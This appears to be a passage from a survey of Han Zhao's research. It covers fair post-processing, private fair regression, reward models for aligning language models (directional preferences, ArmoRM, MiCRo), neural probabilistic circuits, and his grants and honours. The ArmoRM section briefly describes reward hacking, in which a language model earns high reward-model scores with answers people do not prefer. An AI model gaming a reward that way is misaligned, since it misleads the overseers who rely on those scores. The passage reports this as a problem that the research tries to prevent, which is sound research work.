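The membership estimates only need to be right on average among people with the same scores and the same estimates, a form of multicalibration. Any error in these averages adds to the permitted difference between groups. Accuracy is more sensitive to this error, because the bound on the extra prediction error grows as the tolerance α shrinks. If the relative error of the membership estimates is 0.02, the bound is 0.2 at a tolerance of 0.18 but 1 at a tolerance of 0.02, which guarantees nothing. Xian and Zhao show that in some cases the extra prediction error does grow at this rate.

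They tested LinearPost without giving it group membership, using four sources of data:

| Dataset | Examples | Task | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Gender |
| COMPAS | 5,278 | Reoffending | Two racial groups |
| ACSIncome | 1,664,500 | Income, in two or five bands | Gender, or five racial groups |
| BiasBios | 393,423 | Occupation from a biography, 28 classes | Gender |

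LinearPost gave the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness among the post-processing methods in most cases, especially with more than two classes. One other method sometimes achieved higher fairness by searching over many adjustments, but it took much longer. Another ran out of memory when enforcing equalized odds with many classes.

Methods that build fairness into training, including adversarial training, could be more accurate than post-processing but usually couldn't reach the same level of fairness. Xian and Zhao attribute this mainly to optimisation. An adversarial network has to balance two conflicting objectives during training, whereas post-processing solves a linear program, which can be done exactly. However, they cite a 2017 proof by Woodworth and colleagues that post-processing can do worse when the chosen family of models is too limited to contain the true scores.

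Recalibrating the predictors on extra labelled data often improved fairness or accuracy, but not consistently. The method has practical limits. It breaks ties at random, so two people with identical data may receive different predictions, though a user can avoid this by accepting approximate fairness. Combining attributes multiplies the number of groups, so five yes-or-no attributes produce 32. If an organisation later wants to accept more or fewer people, it has to redo the post-processing to keep the result fair.

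### Adding privacy

Post-processing uses data about people's group membership, which may be sensitive. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) addressed this for models that predict numbers. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect an algorithm's output. Replacing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε (about 1.1 when ε = 0.1), so a smaller ε gives stronger privacy.

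Their algorithm divides the range of predictions into bins and counts how many people from each group fall into each bin. It adds random noise to the counts and corrects them so that they form valid distributions. It then computes the barycenter and the moves that change the predictions least overall, as in the non-private method. These later steps use only the noisy counts, so they reveal nothing more about the original data. The algorithm still needs each person's group at prediction time, although Xian and colleagues suggest that it could use predicted membership instead.

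Using fewer, wider bins makes predictions cruder, but with more, narrower bins, each holds fewer people and the noise distorts its count more. On a law school dataset with 21,983 records, the task was to predict undergraduate grades on a scale from 1 to 4. The smallest of the four racial groups had 628 training examples, or about 17 per bin with 36 bins. At ε = 0.1, the noise in each count has a scale of 2/ε = 20 people, which is larger than that average. Using 60 bins was worse than using 36 at almost every level of fairness. A single bin gave exact parity by predicting the same grade for everyone, with a mean squared error of 0.6772.

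At weaker privacy settings the noise made little difference, both here and on a dataset of crime rates in 1,994 US communities. But Xian and colleagues applied the algorithm directly to the true grades and crime rates to isolate the effect of post-processing, so the results leave out the errors of a real prediction model and any accuracy lost by training one privately. The researchers also chose the best bin counts and tolerances after comparing many settings. An organisation would have to make that choice privately too, because tuning on sensitive data can leak information.

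## Language model alignment, interpretable AI and public recognition, 2024–2026

Haoxiang Wang, one of Zhao's doctoral students, led two papers in 2024 on matching language models to human preferences. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), tunes a language model towards answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model is trained on human judgements, typically comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a difference of 2 means about an 88% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring answer.

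A single score for each answer cannot reflect differences in how people rank answers, and it does not show the reasons for a ranking. For example, a reward model may favour long answers whatever their quality, and the language model then learns to write long answers.

### Directional preference alignment

In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) let users state a trade-off between qualities as a direction. With two qualities, helpfulness and verbosity, a direction is a pair of numbers whose squares add up to 1. An answer's reward is the first number times its helpfulness score plus the second times its verbosity score, so (1, 0) rewards only helpfulness, while (0.8, −0.6) also penalises verbosity.

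Suppose a long answer scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and a short one scores 62 and 40. With weights of (1, 0), the long answer has the higher reward, 70 to 62. With weights of (0.8, −0.6), the short answer has the higher reward, because it gets 49.6 − 24 = 25.6 and the long one gets 56 − 36 = 20.

The training has four steps:

1. Train a reward model to predict separate ratings. Wang and colleagues used 37,000 answers with human ratings from the HelpSteer dataset, plus UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four answers each and ratings by GPT-4.
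2. For each prompt, draw five directions at random. Generate 16 answers for each direction and keep the one with the highest reward.
3. Fine-tune the language model on these answers, with the direction written into the instructions that precede the user's message.
4. Use the new model to generate answers to a different half of the prompts, and repeat. There were four rounds in all.

The directions ranged from (1, 0) to about (0.71, −0.71). None rewarded verbosity, because answers with high helpfulness scores already tend to be long. In each round, original UltraFeedback answers made up about 15% of the training data, to keep the model from losing earlier abilities.

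An earlier method, SteerLM, had users request particular scores, such as 10 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity. If no answer has those scores, the model's behaviour is hard to predict. Specifying a direction avoids this problem because some available answer always has the highest reward. Another approach, reward soups, trains a separate model for each quality and averages the models' parameters to suit the user, which takes more storage and computation.

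Wang and colleagues tested their method on Mistral-7B, a small open model. They compared it with SteerLM and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. On 2,000 validation prompts, their model offered better combinations of helpfulness and brevity than either, and these improved with each round. But the scores came from the same reward model that had selected the training answers, so the test favoured their method.

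AlpacaEval 2.0, which used GPT-4 Turbo to judge answers to 805 prompts, was a more independent test. The new model beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo differ in which answers they rate highly. The results are good evidence that users can control length, but weaker evidence that the answers are better.

The method also depends heavily on its reward model. Fine-tuning may amplify any bias in the scores, and a reward model that doesn't detect harmful content may lead the language model to produce it. The experiments covered only the trade-off between helpfulness and length, which the method handled well, but it may not handle ten qualities at once.

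In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) question weighted sums in general. They argue that when two objectives require opposite changes to a model's parameters, using a weighted sum of their training losses can improve one and worsen the other. Their method adjusts each update to reduce the conflict, while limiting how far the update can move from the user's stated weights. In tests on summarisation and safety, it gave better trade-offs than other methods without reward models. Their objection to weighted sums applies less directly to Wang's method, which uses the weighted sum to choose answers and then trains on them in the ordinary way.

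### A reward model with named qualities

Wang's second paper, *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), aims to make the reward model easier to inspect. It introduces ArmoRM, which scores 19 qualities separately and then weights each score according to the prompt.

They started from a reward model based on Llama-3 8B, already trained on comparisons, and kept its parameters fixed. They then used eight datasets to fit a linear layer on top of it that predicts the 19 ratings. Ratings contain information that comparisons lack. A pair of answers rated 1 and 5 gives the same comparison as a pair rated 2 and 3, although the first difference is much larger.

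Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, choosing the multiple so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback.

The last part is a gating network, a small neural network that takes the prompt as input and produces weights that add up to 1. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9. For a mathematics question, the weights might be 0.9 and 0.1, and the first answer has the higher weighted total, 0.84 to 0.63. For a question about poisons, they might be 0.2 and 0.8, and the second has the higher total, 0.84 to 0.42. The gating network was trained on ten datasets of comparisons using a single GPU, and fitting the linear layer took only a CPU.

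RewardBench tests how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. These were the main results, in per cent:

| Model | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B reward model | 89.3 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 |
| ArmoRM with gating, 8B | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 84.2 | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
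| The Llama-3 8B model it started from | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |

ArmoRM performed nearly as well as a model more than 40 times its size. Compared with its starting point, it improved mostly in hard chat and reasoning and got slightly worse at ordinary chat. That comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the design, because ArmoRM was also trained on additional ratings.

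Wang and colleagues' main argument for the design was interpretability. They hoped that people could check a reward model's reasons and so prevent reward hacking, in which a language model earns high scores with answers that people don't prefer. RewardBench measures accuracy, not whether people can do this. The 19 scores also come from the internal features of an opaque 8-billion-parameter model, and a score labelled "honesty" may partly measure something else.

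Others have since continued this work. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), which is about building personalised reward models from separate experts, cites ArmoRM. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) handle length differently, giving it to the reward model as an explicit input along with measures of toxicity, refusal and relevance. This improved accuracy for all ten language models they tested.

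According to dblp, Zhao's other papers in this area include one on the "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities that can follow RLHF. He also co-wrote a guide to the whole RLHF process and, with Yifei He and others, a paper on training reward models with fewer human labels.

### Learning different preferences from simple comparisons

Both of Wang's methods need ratings of individual qualities, which are expensive to collect. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) showed in *MiCRo* how to learn several kinds of preference mainly from ordinary comparisons. The paper, with Zhao as last author, won an Outstanding Paper Award at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing, in November 2025.

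The paper first proves that a single Bradley–Terry model has an unavoidable error when groups of people have different preferences. For example, one group might prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, while an equally large group prefers it 10% of the time. A single model has to predict the same probability for both groups, and its best prediction is 50%.

The theorem expresses this error in cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly predicted probabilities fit the outcomes. The extra loss is at least 2ρK times the variance between the groups' preferences, where K is the number of groups and each group makes up at least a fraction ρ of the population. In the example, the variance is 0.16, so the bound is 2 × 0.5 × 2 × 0.16 = 0.32, and the actual extra loss is about 0.37. A larger network can't reduce this loss, because the missing information is the user's group.

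The first of MiCRo's two stages adds several scoring heads to a frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters, and a router sets each head's weight based on the prompt. The heads and router learn together from comparisons, without labels for what each head should represent. A penalty discourages the router from relying on one head for everything.

In the second stage, the router also receives context, such as an instruction to judge answers by their clarity. It learns from about 50 labelled examples for each quality. For each example, the algorithm multiplies every head's weight by a factor that increases with the probability the head gave the preferred answer, then rescales the weights so they add to 1. If two heads start with equal weights and gave the preferred answer probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their new weights are 0.8 and 0.2 at the simplest setting. The router then learns to produce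 these weights from the prompt and context.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, HelpSteer2, with five qualities, and RPR, with nine. The table gives average accuracy:

| Method | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 0.763 | 0.659 |
| Several heads with fixed weights | 0.760 | 0.784 |
| ArmoRM | 0.711 | 0.840 |
| MiCRo | 0.783 | 0.822 |
| MiCRo's heads, reweighted using labelled test examples | 0.788 | 0.897 |

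MiCRo beat ArmoRM on HelpSteer2 and came close on RPR, although ArmoRM is larger and learned from more than 500,000 detailed labels. However, MiCRo had the advantage of adjusting its weights to the stated quality. When Shen and colleagues picked the best head for each quality (last row), accuracy on RPR reached 0.921, which suggests that the heads had learned more than the router could use.

The gain was smaller when the training and test data came from different sources. After training on a large general set of comparisons, MiCRo scored 0.811 on RPR, against 0.800 for a single reward model.

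The experiments also differ from the theorem, which describes groups of people who disagree. Shen and colleagues made their HelpSteer2 and RPR comparisons from ratings of different qualities, and excluded pairs from the training data when every rating favoured the same response. They therefore tested whether the model could separate criteria such as clarity and humour, which may be easier than learning what individual people want.

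Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their contexts were explicit and partly synthetic, whereas real users often reveal their wishes only indirectly, over a conversation. Because nobody labels the heads, a head could also learn a harmful preference. The researchers propose testing each head on safety datasets and switching off any that gives high scores to answers people rejected.

### Neural probabilistic circuits

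Zhao's group also worked on interpretable image classification, using the probabilistic circuits he had studied since Waterloo. *Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) splits a classifier into two parts. A neural network recognises attributes of an image, such as colour and shape, and a probabilistic circuit then computes the class from those attributes.

Suppose the network gives a traffic sign a 90% chance of being round and a 10% chance of being triangular. It also gives an 80% chance that the text is "30" and a 20% chance that it is "80". If every round sign with "30" on it is a 30 km/h limit, the probability of that class is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The 80 km/h limit gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the remaining 0.10 goes to triangular signs. In general, the model multiplies the probability of each combination of attributes by the circuit's probability of the class given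 that combination, then adds up the results.

This calculation assumes that the attributes contain everything needed to identify the class and that they are independent of each other once the image is known.

Training has three stages. The network first learns to recognise the attributes from labelled images. The researchers then build the circuit, either learning it from data or writing it by hand. For the learned version, they set the weights with the algorithm that Zhao, Poupart and Gordon published in 2016. In the handmade version, each rule, such as "round, red and with a slash means no entry", becomes a product node, and a single sum node weights the rules by how often they occur. Finally, the researchers train the network and circuit together to predict the class.

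Chen and colleagues also prove that, under their two assumptions, the whole model's error is at most the sum of the errors on the individual attributes plus twice the circuit's error, all measured by total variation distance. With four attribute errors of 0.01 each and a circuit error of 0.02, the model's error is at most 0.08. Developers can lower this bound by reducing any one attribute error or the circuit error.

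They compared the design with an ordinary neural network and with concept bottleneck models, which predict yes-or-no concepts such as "red" and usually feed them to a linear classifier. The table shows accuracy in per cent on sums of two handwritten digits, German traffic signs, celebrity faces and 50 kinds of animal:

| Model | Digit sums | Traffic signs | Faces | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
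| Ordinary network | 99.06 | 99.94 | 36.96 | 93.35 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 98.61 | 99.81 | 16.55 | 82.29 |
| Neural probabilistic circuit, learned | 99.17 | 99.89 | 33.74 | 87.28 |
| Neural probabilistic circuit, handmade | 99.19 | 99.94 | 31.73 | 68.52 |

The new design matched the ordinary network on digits and traffic signs, where all the models were nearly perfect. On animals, the learned circuit's error rate was 12.7%, almost twice the ordinary network's 6.7%, although Chen and colleagues describe the gaps on this and the remaining dataset as small. The circuit was clearly better than the concept bottleneck model on both of these datasets.

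The handmade circuit did poorly on animals because they have so many possible combinations of attributes. Its accuracy on them was only 23.5% before the final stage of training.

The model provides two kinds of explanation. The first is the combination of attributes that contributed most to the prediction. For one traffic sign, this was a red circle with the text "30", which matched the human labels. Among correctly classified images, the match rate was close to 100% in every case except the handmade circuit on animals. This is evidence that the attributes kept their meaning through the final stage of training, which rewards only the right class and could have changed that meaning. The match rate doesn't show how reliable the explanations are when the model is wrong.

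The second kind applies to mistakes. An algorithm searches for changes to the attribute probabilities that would make the correct class more likely. In one example, the model predicted that two digits added up to 11. Changing its reading of the second digit from 4 to 9 gave the right answer, 16. In another, raising the probability of "brown" changed the prediction from horse to deer. These corrections usually worked on digits and traffic signs but less often on faces and animals.

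The neural network that recognises the attributes remains a black box. It might identify an animal's colour from the background, and the circuit's inference would then be valid but based on a false premise. Someone also has to choose and label suitable attributes, which is easier for traffic signs than for most subjects.

Weixin Chen and Zhao followed this with *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025), a NeurIPS paper on protecting the models from small, deliberate changes to an image that cause errors. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) extends the approach to cause and effect.

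### Grants, public statements and honours

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Zhao two awards in 2025 (Adams, 2025). The first, a CAREER award of $600,000, funds research on post-processing until July 2030. The research aims to make models fairer between groups, improve their performance across tasks and datasets, and trace their behaviour to their training data, with methods that can scale to large language models. The second, a CISE Core award of $500,000, funds work on neural probabilistic circuits until August 2028. Zhao's group plans to release open-source software from both projects.

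Zhao said in the same article that deep neural networks perform impressively, but people call them black boxes because "it's difficult to understand exactly how they make decisions". He considers this a particular problem now that developers are training ever larger models and using them in many real-world applications. He attributes the difficulty to the complex functions that networks learn, which "lack transparent, human-understandable structure". He said the CISE Core project is meant to produce a system that is interpretable by design.

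Zhao's other honours as a faculty member, apart from those for teaching, are mostly for researchers early in their careers. The Siebel School of Computing and Data Science lists the following:

| Year | Honour | What it recognises |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Facebook Research Award | A research proposal in statistics |
| 2023 | Kavli Fellow, National Academy of Sciences | Selection for a symposium of young scientists |
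| 2024 | AAAI New Faculty Highlights | Promising research by new faculty, presented at an AI conference |
| 2024 | Google Research Scholar Award | Research by an early-career professor |
| 2025 | NSF CAREER Award | Research and teaching plans of early-career faculty |
| 2025 | EMNLP Outstanding Paper Award | The MiCRo paper |
| 2026 | Dean's Award for Excellence in Research | Research at the university's engineering college |
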